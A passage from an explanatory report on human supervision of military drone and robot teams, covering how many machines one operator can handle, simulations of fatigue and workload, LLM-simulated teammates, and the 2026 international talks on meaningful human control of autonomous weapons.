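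Commander 1 had far more overload with 26 virtual vehicles than with about 90 real ones. The comparison is imperfect because speech data was missing on the 11th and the researchers filled in an average. But the longest spell of overload of the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, also came with relatively few vehicles. It happened on the 17th, when the radio network had been failing. The team had just switched to 30 virtual vehicles, and Commander 2 was trying to issue orders that didn't go through.

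The next notable spell lasted three minutes and 35 seconds on the 16th, while the same commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which the mock enemy had disabled and which needed new batteries. Visitors had watched the first 35 minutes of that shift, and the team had launched everything at once for them. Overload made up 16% of the estimates during the visit and 5% afterwards. Commander 2 would normally have waited for blocked vehicles to free themselves, but with an audience began sorting them out by hand.

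Choosing vehicles by hand was also what the commanders complained about most. In one early shift, the software would assign real and virtual vehicles to the same order, so Commander 1 had to pick out the virtual ones. Commander 1 knew that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew, and recalled feeling "red lined". On another occasion, the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. It was also hard work to steer a ground robot to within a couple of feet of a marker, and to answer a colleague who kept switching between questions and new orders. Starting a phase of the prepared plan took little effort, although it made Commander 1 anxious.

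These findings fit the idea that plays save effort until they fail. To avoid overloading a supervisor, a planner should probably give more weight to a bad radio link than to a 91st drone.

### The people around the commander

The headline ratio leaves out many people. Others monitored safety in the field, changed drone batteries and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. One person walked through the launch area with a device that "revived" disabled drones. A team leader told the commander what to do next, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. An army that planned for one soldier per hundred machines would lack the staff for jobs such as changing batteries.

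Both commanders had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017, and used its interface for three to eight hours a week, so they were far from typical soldiers. Their performance shows what is possible with long practice, but two people are too few to estimate how much ability varies.

The coded markers made it much easier to find an enemy. A robot's camera read a marker and the software looked up its meaning, so the commander never had to tell a soldier from a farmer in a blurred image. Adams and colleagues expect that real sensors may raise the load because they make false identifications. Live video might help, but the team found in earlier exercises that the pictures were too poor and the connection too unreliable to be of much use outdoors.

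The load figures are unreliable and could be too low or too high. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average visual load from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. This could hide real peaks, because the job consists largely of looking. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around its average. Stress probably created some false peaks as well. At the start of the long spell on the 16th, the algorithm put Commander 2's physical load at 62.8, although Adams and colleagues say the commander was moving far too little for that. Commander 2's own ratings at that moment gave an overall load of only 39.

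A more basic problem is that estimating fan-out requires knowing the level of performance, but the study measured load, stress and fatigue instead of, for example, the share of markers the swarm found. The researchers judged the missions successful, but the exercise can't show whether one commander with 50 vehicles would have done better.

### When the number changes

At Fort Campbell the number of active vehicles kept changing as batteries ran out and the mock enemy disabled some of them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues studied how such changes affect a person's workload in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). In an online experiment, thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7.

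In the first experiment, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of 4 to 16. Compared with clips where the number had stayed the same, people generally rated their load the same or higher after a small decrease, and the same or lower after a small increase. When the number changed by eight or more, this pattern faded, and accuracy began to fall after increases and improve after decreases.

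Hunt and colleagues think that some load carries over from the larger swarm, and that a large change in swarm size resets the viewer's attention. For small changes, another possible explanation is that somebody who has just answered 5 may be inclined to answer 5 again. Small changes hardly affected accuracy, so the evidence for carried-over load comes almost entirely from the ratings.

The paper suggests that designers could use large changes to "shock" operators out of the leftover load. Large increases would be risky in an armed team, because they made participants less accurate and some reported feeling stressed or panicked. Taking several drones away at once looks safer, provided someone else can watch them.

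The study is too small and artificial to set a limit on how many drones one person can supervise. Its clips last only seven seconds, so they can't show whether leftover cognitive load lasts ten seconds or ten minutes. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software can do most of the monitoring in practice, so a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

The Army Research Laboratory's simulation, dated September 30, 2026, came closer to soldiers' work. Its 13 soldiers faced an opposing force controlled by people, and Military Times reports that they adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate. That is a good sign for mixed teams of aircraft and ground robots. But the soldiers ran the formation together, so the result is little evidence of how many machines one soldier could have supervised alone. A test of fan-out would have to keep adding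 machines until performance dropped.

### Robots that needed more soldiers

The Army's robotic combat vehicles, meant as scouts and escorts for crewed vehicles, are an example of machines with a short neglect time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2023) described the Army's hope that better navigation and AI might eventually let one operator control several of them.

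By 2024 the Army's expectations for the early versions were much more modest. According to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required to maneuver Army’s early Robotic* (2024), the Army planned on one control vehicle with five soldiers for every two robots. One soldier would drive, and two would operate each robot remotely. In a July 2024 exercise, a cavalry troop found that it needed three control vehicles, rather than two, for four robots. If the third vehicle also carried five soldiers, the total rose from 10 to 15, or nearly four soldiers per robot. The troop used the three-vehicle arrangement at the National Training Center that September, the Army News Service reports.

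The Army had already paired two control vehicles with four robots in its first experiment with soldiers, at Fort Carson, which Roque describes in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*. So the ratio got worse between the two trials, at least for this troop.

*Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts* (Minadeo, 2024) quotes the general in charge of the Army's ground combat programmes, who called the autonomy "not that great" and said soldiers had to step in a lot. Control crews also had to stay within radio range of the robots, which Breaking Defense (2024) reported in July 2024 was 1,000 to 2,000 metres in open country and as little as 500 metres among trees or buildings. The third vehicle was there partly to let the platoon work across different radio nets, so the extra soldiers are not all evidence that operators were overloaded.

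The Army assigned two people to each robot, plus a driver for the vehicle they sat in. The fan-out formula can't produce a ratio like this because it assumes that one person can do everything a machine needs. Its lowest value, at a neglect time of zero, is one machine per person.

Driving has improved since then. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA test of four autonomous ground vehicles at Fort Knox in mid-October 2026. An operator received a tip about a simulated threat and sent the group to the area. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but the operator had to approve any engagement. One person directing four robots is a great advance on the 15 soldiers needed for four in the earlier cavalry exercise, though that exercise involved reconnaissance and security missions and this was a demonstration. DARPA planned further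 tests with serving soldiers for December. If the driving proves reliable, the supervisor will spend most of their time judging targets, which better navigation won't shorten.

### What the number depends on

| Trial | People in control | Machines | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic combat vehicles, 2024 | About 15, including drivers | 4 | Steer the robots remotely |
| DARPA ground vehicles, 2026 | 1 operator | 4 | Choose the area, approve engagements |
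| OFFSET, Adams and colleagues | 1 commander, with a support team | 81 to 93 real, plus virtual | Start plans, issue tactics, sort out problems |
| OFFSET, Taranta and colleagues | 1 user | 174 | Issue group tactics |

These trials differ in almost every way, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The results suggest that the number of machines one person can supervise depends mostly on how often a machine needs a human decision and how long that decision takes. One order can cover a whole group when the machines do similar work and the software can choose which ones to use. The number falls when several problems occur at once, when the supervisor has to talk to other people, or when nobody else is there to deal with batteries and breakdowns.

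A planner would do better to store neglect and interaction times for each kind of machine and job, measured from exercise logs, with separate values for good and bad conditions, than to store "five drones" as a fixed trait of the supervisor, as the earlier example did. Suppose jamming cuts the drones' neglect time from 90 seconds to 30, while each intervention still takes 20 seconds. With four drones, the average wait rises from 14 seconds to 34, so each drone spends more time waiting for help than working alone. To bring the wait back under 15 seconds, the supervisor could supervise only two drones.

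## How are models of the whole team tested, and how do their errors spread?

A simulation of a whole team feeds the output of one model into the next. For example, a worse fatigue score makes a job take longer, and the resulting backlog adds to the person's load. Researchers have built many such simulations but have seldom compared them with real teams. An error in one person's score often doesn't change the plan, but the same error in everybody's score can make the plan fail.

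### Joining the models

In a discrete-event simulation, the clock jumps from one event to the next, such as an alert arriving or a soldier finishing a job. Suppose the drone supervisor in the invented section receives alerts at 0, 10 and 30 seconds and, according to the skill model, needs 12 seconds to check each one when fully effective. At 76.7% effectiveness, the score after the short night, each check takes 15.6 seconds, so the second alert waits 5.6 seconds instead of 2. If the vehicle is out of sight five seconds after the alert, the simulation records a miss.

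A load model can run alongside the team simulation, adding up the supervisor's open tasks and slowing the work further when the total is too high. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2011) argue in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* that such simulations need to include the operator's workload. IMPRINT, the Army's workload tool, is a similar kind of simulation.

System dynamics tracks quantities that rise and fall continuously, such as the trust variable in the earlier model from the Australian review, rather than individual alerts. This makes it well suited to modelling feedback. Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust on Performance in Multiple Robot Control*, applied it to a simulated search and rescue with several robots. Operators took manual control when they lost trust in the planning software. Those who rarely did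 so performed worst, but those who did so most reported a higher workload and performed no better than moderate users. The model links trust, workload and performance in loops, and it matched the performance of three groups of operators to within 2.3%. Gao and colleagues based the model on what they had found in the experiment, so the match is weaker evidence than an accurate prediction about new operators would be.

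A third method models little more than the order of the work. *Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams* (Langley and MacLellan, 2025) represents each member as a token that moves through a network of tasks. Each step has a time and a chance of success. In their model of the game Dice Adventure, three players each search for an orb and then meet at a tower, and nobody can go on until all three have arrived. The model only estimates how long the team will take and how likely it is to succeed, without playing the game.

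The same rule would apply to a delivery that can't start until the machine-gunner, the carriers and the report from the road are all ready. If each has a 90% chance of being on time and their delays are independent, the delivery has a 73% chance of starting on time. Some errors have no effect because the team is already waiting for someone slower. If the gunner needs 20 minutes to get ready and the carriers need 30, the gunner can be nine minutes slower than predicted without delaying anybody.

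Langley and MacLellan also modelled Space Transit, a game in which an AI agent connects stations to train lines, sometimes inefficiently, while a person improves the lines. The simulation predicted that the team would keep playing twice as long with this help. They give no results from human players for either game, and the models don't yet include communication or authority. Both gaps matter for the invented section, where radio messages cause the worst peaks in load and only the leader may approve the use of force. Token models are still a cheap way to discard bad team designs before anyone builds a robot.

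### Sandia's 47 factors

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, had a "system of systems" simulation of many kinds of military equipment working together. The equipment was modelled in detail, but the simulated soldiers always performed perfectly. When Sandia's researchers added a simple model of sleep loss and assumed a 72-hour mission without sleep, the unavailability of command vehicles rose by 30%.

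Miller and Lawton (2006), in *Human Performance Modeling for System of Systems Analytics*, then looked for other factors worth adding. They listed 47, including heat, fear and poor training, and set them against 22 tasks from a planned Army brigade. Most came from the literature, but the researchers found nothing written about hunger in combat and added it themselves after talking to a veteran. One of them graded all 1,034 combinations from the literature. A Special Forces major and a former Marine sergeant did the same from experience. The grades were no effect, mild (a loss of 10 to 30%), moderate (35 to 65%) and severe (70 to 100%). Each factor then received a total:

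score = mild grades + 2 × moderate grades + 3 × severe grades

Injury, mental fatigue, poor training, physical fatigue and thirst scored among the highest. The sergeant's top ten shared nine factors with the list from the literature, and the major's shared six. The major at first marked almost everything as severe, so the researchers asked for more variation to tell which factors mattered most. The weights therefore partly reflect that request.

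The totals can also mislead a planner. A factor that slightly impairs all 22 tasks scores 22, while one that makes seven tasks nearly impossible and doesn't affect the others scores 21. The second factor matters far more to a planner assigning someone to one of those seven tasks.

Miller and Lawton ranked the factors but did not put them into the simulation. That would also have required curves showing how much harm each level of heat or thirst does, and for many factors the literature had no numbers. They had considered detailed models of the mind, but these would have needed data on thousands of soldiers. As one compromise, they suggest using such models only for the few commanders whose decisions direct the battle.

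### DARPA's simulated teammates

Researchers can use language models to simulate people without writing a rule for each factor. *Industry asked for modeling and simulation to evaluate artificial intelligence* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, January 2024) reported that DARPA was inviting proposals for EMHAT (Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams). According to DARPA's *EMHAT*, researchers use generative AI to create varied simulated teammates, or "digital twins", that work with AI systems on tasks resembling military operations. They then measure how often the team completes its task compared with a baseline, and how the AI adapts to the simulated people.

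The published results come mainly from VirT-Lab, a simulator built by the company Aptima and several universities. FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025) reports about 700 simulated missions in which two simulated people and an AI agent rescued victims. The AI's reliability and the people's readiness to trust were critical to success, and a reliable AI reduced cognitive load. These findings are plausible, but they may partly reflect what was built into the simulation, because the researchers chose how trusting the simulated people were and the language model's training data probably included a great deal about trust in machines.

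Comparing simulated teams with real ones is more informative. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) ran 20 simulations in which a medic, an engineer and a transporter looked for 35 victims. Real teams of three had already done this mission in the video game Minecraft. The simulated members answered an adapted version of the real teams' survey and rated their teams lower than the real members had on all six measures. The gaps were largest in coordination and leadership and smallest in trust. The ratings are opinions about the team, so even a perfect match wouldn't have shown that simulated teams make the same mistakes as real ones.

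In another test, the researchers stopped the simulated members from talking to each other. The team still rescued everyone, in 718 steps compared with 731 when members could talk. Almutairi and colleagues conclude that communication wasn't critical in such a simple search. They are probably right, so a planner can't use this scenario to estimate how losing a radio link would affect a team.

*Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier EMHAT paper, had five language models write a rescue team's chat and compared it with a real team's. All five were too positive. They also tended towards polite, conventional behaviour, which makes it hard to simulate a difficult colleague. Those were mostly small models from 2024, and later ones write much better dialogue. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a digital twin can copy behaviour but not the physiology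 that causes it. That limitation is likely to last longer. A simulated supervisor does not get sleepy, so someone has to specify how a sleepy person behaves.

### Do language models make human mistakes?

AI agents answering as people are better at reproducing average answers than the differences between people. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, asked an AI agent to do three computer tasks as if it were a person and then fill in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The agent's average ratings correlated with those of 162 online volunteers at up to 0.834. Part of that correlation may come from easy contrasts, such as a chatbot conversation taking more mental than physical effort.

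The agent detected when Kuo and colleagues had made a task harder, but it tended to overestimate the increase. For two of the three tasks, it also differed from the volunteers in ranking how demanding two harder versions were, and a planner needs that ranking to choose between two assignments.

When language models simulate people, their answers usually vary much too little. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave the highest possible rating in every trial of one kind, and its answers over many runs varied far less than those of different people. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found similarly little variety among simulated shoppers, although some models reproduced the relative appeal of different brands well. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), simulated patients' answers about trust in health care clustered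 around the middle of the scale.

Understating how much people vary would be a serious fault in a simulation of soldiers. If scores follow a bell curve, about 14% of soldiers like the Dutch combat lifesavers would score below 60% six months after their course. Simulated soldiers with the same average but a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 11 would almost never score that low, so the simulation would leave out the medics most likely to lose a patient.

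Training a language model on human data can help it predict behaviour, up to a point. Centaur was trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological tasks. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) reports that it predicted behaviour better than specialised models did, but argues that it models behaviour without cognition. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Centaur stopped following human patterns when researchers reworded the questions. A model of a military team could fail in the same way if the army changed the wording of its alerts.

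Machines can also make different mistakes when they work with simulated people instead of real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents left out information or got it wrong in 31.4% of cases with simulated users, compared with 12.2 to 23.6% with real users, depending on the group. Language models also get worse when overloaded, and *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) cites falls in performance of 50 to 60% at the highest loads. But they don't necessarily fail at the same point as a soldier or in the same way.

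### One score, ten points too high

Suppose the sleep records overstate how much the drone supervisor slept, so the planner's fatigue score, on which higher means more rested, is 10 points too high. A rested supervisor can handle five drones, and the planner assigns only whole drones. The supervisor should therefore get four drones at a score of 80% or more, three from 60% and two from 40%.

| Moment | True score | Planner's score | Drones the supervisor can handle | Drones assigned |
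|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 after a full night | 87.3% | 97.3% | 4 | 4 |
| 22:00 after four hours' sleep | 76.7% | 86.7% | 3 | **4** |
| 01:00, still awake | 61.3% | 71.3% | 3 | 3 |
| 04:00, still awake | 55.6% | 65.6% | 2 | **3** |

The error changes the assignment only when the true score is less than 10 points below a cut-off. With cut-offs 20 points apart, this is true of half of all possible scores. At 22:00 after the short night, a planner using the wrong score leaves all four drones where they are, when the right score would have made it look for someone else to take the fourth, such as the rested supervisor in the neighbouring section.

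The overload check may not catch the mistake. If the planner lowers the overload threshold in proportion to fatigue, as in the earlier example, the wrong fatigue score gives a threshold of 52 instead of 46, so a load of 50 passes. The two checks agree because both use the wrong score. The log of how quickly the supervisor answers alerts doesn't depend on the sleep records, so it is more likely to reveal the error.

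Time estimates are wrong in every row of the table. After the short night, a job that takes 10 minutes at full effectiveness takes 13, but the planner allows 11.5. Four such jobs in a row finish six minutes late. The delay matters only if someone is waiting for them, for example if the gunner can't move until the supervisor has checked the road.

### When everyone's score is wrong

The planner scores the earlier platoon of 25 at 80% on average, so it counts them as 20 fully rested soldiers. The task needs 18. If one soldier's score is 10 points too high, the platoon is really worth 19.9. Independent errors in everybody's scores would mostly cancel, like the individual differences in the earlier example. But if every score is 10 points too high, the platoon is worth only 17.5, which is too few for the task.

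An error of this kind could easily happen, for example when a roster shows that everybody slept but shelling kept them all awake. The fatigue model itself could also cause one. Halving SAFTE's uncertain drain of 1% per waking hour would raise everybody's score by about 10 points after 20 hours awake.

A shared error also weakens the backup plan. If everyone looks more rested than they are, the planner won't call for help, and if it does, the neighbouring supervisor may have lost the same night's sleep. The ranking of soldiers stays the same, because adding 10 points to everybody's score leaves the same person freshest, but the planner may misjudge whether the unit is fit to start the mission.

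### Tired and busy at once

The simplest way to combine factors is to multiply them. Miller and Lawton describe an Army model from 1986 in which the average soldier's mental test category cut hits on a target to 85% of the ideal, 24 hours of continuous operations cut them to about 65%, and seven hours of high heat cut them to about 10%. Multiplying the three gives about 5%. Nobody collected data to check that figure. The method assumes that heat reduces a tired soldier's performance by the same proportion as a rested soldier's.

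Swain and Guttmann's 1983 table for nuclear plant operators, which Miller and Lawton reprint, shows how wrong this assumption could be. The baseline is a skilled operator doing a step-by-step job under ideal stress. Moderately high stress alone doubles the chance of an error, while being a novice or doing a job that keeps changing has no effect on its own. Multiplying these effects predicts that a stressed novice doing a changing job will make twice as many errors as the skilled operator, but the table gives ten times as many. Its values come from experience with accidents rather than a controlled experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

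Multiplying a load estimate by the fatigue score can also exaggerate the harm. Tired people feel more load from the same work, so if the estimate comes from the supervisor's own ratings, the planner counts some of the tiredness twice.

Finding the right way to combine the effects of fatigue and load requires testing people who are both tired and busy. Suppose a supervisor judges 95% of alerts correctly when rested with little to do, 85% when rested and busy, and 85% when tired with little to do. Multiplying the two losses predicts 76% for a tired, busy supervisor. The real figure could be 80% or 60%, and more data on the first three conditions can't determine it. Sandia's 47 factors form 1,081 pairs, so an army would have to choose a few to test. Fatigue and load should be among the first because they often occur together.

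Some effects can't be modelled with a multiplier. In a study of tank crews that Miller and Lawton cite, gunners under high workload took ten seconds instead of six to get a detected target in their sights. The crews also fired at the closest target, whereas under low workload they chose the most dangerous one. A simulation that only slowed the crew down would miss this change in target choice.

### People respond to the planner

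A model fitted to people's behaviour before the planner is introduced may become inaccurate afterwards. Suppose the planner takes a drone away whenever the supervisor answers slowly. A supervisor who wants to keep the drones can answer faster by checking less, and one who wants a break can answer slowly on purpose. In the first case, the logged response times improve while the supervisor misses more of the machine's errors.

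This can happen without anyone trying to influence the planner. Nguyen and colleagues note that people under a heavier workload may accept more of a machine's suggestions without trusting it more. If a planner treats acceptance as a sign that there is no problem, it might give the supervisor another drone. The added workload leads the supervisor to accept even more suggestions, and the planner again detects no problem. A system dynamics model can represent this loop, but measuring its strength requires a trial in which the planner actually reassigns people's tasks.

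### What a proper test would need

Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for the Pentagon's testing office, that knowledge of the individual members can't predict how the team will perform. Besides testing each member, testers should measure how members share information, shift tasks among themselves and step in for each other. A mission can succeed by luck, so its result alone may not reveal a weakness.

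*Human-Robot Teams Informed by Human Performance Moderator Functions* (Adams and DeLoach, 2012) tested IMPRINT models of a person working with either a human or a robot partner against experiments with real people. In one scenario, the partner guided an untrained volunteer through sorting disaster victims by how urgently they needed care. In the other, the pair made decisions together. The models predicted workload well in both scenarios. In the second, they also predicted reaction times well for human pairs, but severely underestimated them for human-robot pairs. An army that had tested the model only on human pairs would have expected mixed pairs to react much faster than they did.

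Adams and DeLoach built a task allocator that accounts for human performance. In tests on simulated people, it reduced workload while still completing every task.

To test a whole-team model convincingly, researchers would fix its predictions in advance and compare them with results from soldiers whose data they hadn't used to build it. The soldiers would work through the night with real machines while the planner reassigned their tasks. Another group would follow a simple fixed plan, because a complicated model is only worth using if it does better than that. Simulated soldiers could help researchers choose which situations to test. Using them to replace some of the real soldiers would require more evidence, since *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that a digital twin's resemblance to people doesn't establish how many fewer people researchers need to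 measure.

The published evidence is far from this standard. Langley and MacLellan report only simulations, as does FAIS Lab. Sandia's weights came from published research and two veterans. Kuo and colleagues used paid online participants and excluded 26 submissions for low quality, but a commander can't exclude tired soldiers' poor work in this way. Of the 12 people who tried out VirT-Lab, eight were academics and three were students. The three simulation experts trusted it least, rating it 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the five novices. The adaptive planners described earlier were tested with real people, but only a few dozen at a time, in missions that lasted minutes.

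## What does meaningful human control require of the people in the team?

Meaningful human control requires a person who has enough time, information, competence and alertness to judge a use of force, and the power to refuse it. These five requirements follow from the main accounts of the concept, though no treaty lists them. A planner can check time fairly well, alertness roughly, and information, competence and the power to refuse only in part, but it can't check whether the person understood what they approved.

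### Four accounts of control

In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 responded to British policy on autonomous weapons by calling for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and the phrase spread from there. The group started from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. It also assumed that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any useful sense.

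In 2016 Article 36 listed four requirements for meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Because "attack" is a legal term that can cover several shots, Article 36 was not asking for a person to approve every shot, but it did want to stop armies from using one approval for a whole campaign.

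The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its actions.

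An armed robot that can't recognise surrender, and that nobody can stop in time, fails the tracking condition because the section leader's reason for not shooting a surrendering soldier has no effect on what the robot does. If the robot behaves perfectly but the army never trained the leader to use it, the tracing condition could still hold if an engineer or a senior commander has the understanding that the leader lacks. This is a weakness of the tracing condition, because meeting it doesn't show that the person on duty is in control.

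The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies more on bans. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon launched against the bus while it carries soldiers might hit it when it is carrying civilians again, a mistake that is much less likely with a tank.

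The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the US standard. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) quotes its central sentence, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The US government has explained at the UN that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that judgement about the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon.

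| Account | What people must control | What it asks of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Each individual attack | Good information, timely judgement, a chance to intervene, accountability |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The whole system of people and machines | At least one person who understands it and can answer for it |
| ICRC | What the weapon may attack, where and for how long | The ability to anticipate and limit the effects |
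| Directive 3000.09 | The use of force | Judgement, at a level that suits the case |

None of the four accounts requires a person to approve every target. The invented section's rule that only a person may judge engagement requests is therefore stricter than all of them. The accounts differ most on whether a weapon may attack a particular target that nobody has looked at. The US standard may allow this if a commander judged the situation soundly beforehand, while the ICRC would never allow it if the target is a person.

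### The law at the end of 2026

No treaty defines meaningful human control. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, the convention's group of experts adopted a list of elements that an agreement could contain.

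The wording became weaker during drafting. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft from December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the September session, Bonnie Docherty asked the drafters to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". A week later the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He spoke of "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether the control has to be human.

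The December draft also changes the standard for understanding the weapons. In den Bosch described a requirement that their use and effects "can be understood". Under the draft, states should ensure that their capabilities and limitations "are understood", through testing and through training for operators and commanders. A section leader who has a good manual but has never read it would meet the requirement In den Bosch described, but not the draft's.

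Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Türkiye joined the consensus, but a United Nations transcript records its delegate saying that the text sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

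The review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the list. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the conference ended early on Saturday, November 21, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The experts can recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and noted that 163 states had backed such negotiations in a UN resolution the month before.

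Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations.

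The position of the larger European states is less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which retells a Guardian report, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. The article also describes European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or open to one. Both statements may be true, since a country can be open to a protocol and still resist binding rules.

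Armies building planners now will therefore have to rely on national policy and existing humanitarian law for at least two more years. That law already requires a good deal of judgement from an attacker, who has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions. According to the December draft, these obligations fall on states and individuals, "not on machines".

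### Five demands on a person

Alertness is the only one of the five demands that mainly concerns the person's state. Logs, training records and the plan provide most of the evidence for the other four.

| Demand | What a planner can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How many requests are waiting, and how long each one was open | Whether the person spent that time thinking about it |
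| Information | Whether the video is live and how old the positions are | Whether the person noticed the detail that mattered |
| Competence | The date and result of the last realistic test | How the person handles a case unlike any in the test |
| Alertness | The sleep forecast, and answers that are slower than usual | How well this person copes with a short night, unless someone has measured it |
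| Power to refuse | Who has authority, and whether the plan has a branch for a refusal | Whether the person is afraid to use it |

The requirements for time and information come from Article 36's list. Competence follows from the tracing condition, at least if that condition applies to the person on duty, because someone who can't tell a friendly vehicle from an enemy one doesn't understand what the system is about to do. The infantry soldiers in the earlier skills experiment lost this ability within two months, so a qualification that is several months old is weak evidence of control.

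None of the four accounts mentions sleep, but alertness is also a demand on the team because the other demands depend on it. A leader who has been awake for 20 hours may have the training and the live picture and still miss the child beside the truck.

The power to refuse is the easiest requirement to meet formally, since it takes only authority for the leader, a "no" button on the screen and a plan that allows for refusal. But if approving takes one tap and refusing takes a written explanation to battalion headquarters, a busy leader has a reason to approve. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the leader has real control, because a leader who never refuses may be afraid to, may have stopped checking, or may be working with very good software. To tell these apart, somebody has to send the leader some requests that should be refused.

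### Ninety minutes of judgement in an hour

Suppose the drones and their software produce 30 engagement requests an hour, and judging one properly takes three minutes. The leader has to look at the picture, check where friendly troops and civilians are, and consider whether the strike is worth the risk. Thirty requests would take 90 minutes of attention every hour, so one person can't judge them all properly.

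If 30 requests arrived every hour, a leader working without a break could judge 20 of them, and the queue would grow by ten an hour. After the first hour, a new request would wait half an hour before the leader opened it, and by then the vehicle may have moved or may belong to somebody else.

The leader could also keep up by spending only two minutes on each request, or by judging 20 properly and approving the other ten unread. If the software is correct about 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, about two of the ten unread requests are for strikes on the wrong vehicle.

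More judges would help. The table assumes that requests arrive at random and that judging times vary around an average of three minutes, as in the earlier calculation of how long drones wait for help:

| People judging requests | Share of time each is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 100% | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 75% | 3.9 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 28 seconds |
| 4 | 38% | 5 seconds |

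Two people have 120 minutes of attention for 90 minutes of work, but a request would still wait longer than it takes to judge, so three people is a more sensible minimum. The invented section has only one person with authority to approve the use of force, so it would have to borrow two more or receive fewer requests.

Fatigue makes the shortage worse. If judging slows in proportion to the SAFTE fatigue score, a request takes 3.9 minutes at 22:00 after the short night, so one person can judge 15 an hour. At 04:00 a request takes 5.4 minutes, so one person can judge 11. The proportional slowdown is a guess and may be too optimistic, because tired people can also keep up their speed but make worse judgments.

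The three-minute figure is also invented. An army would have to measure how long sound judgements take by giving officers recorded cases with known answers and finding the point at which extra time no longer improves their decisions. The result would differ between a tank in an empty field and a pickup truck in a village. Even a rough estimate would let a planner reject, before the mission, a plan that leaves people too little time to exercise the control it requires.

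### Automation bias

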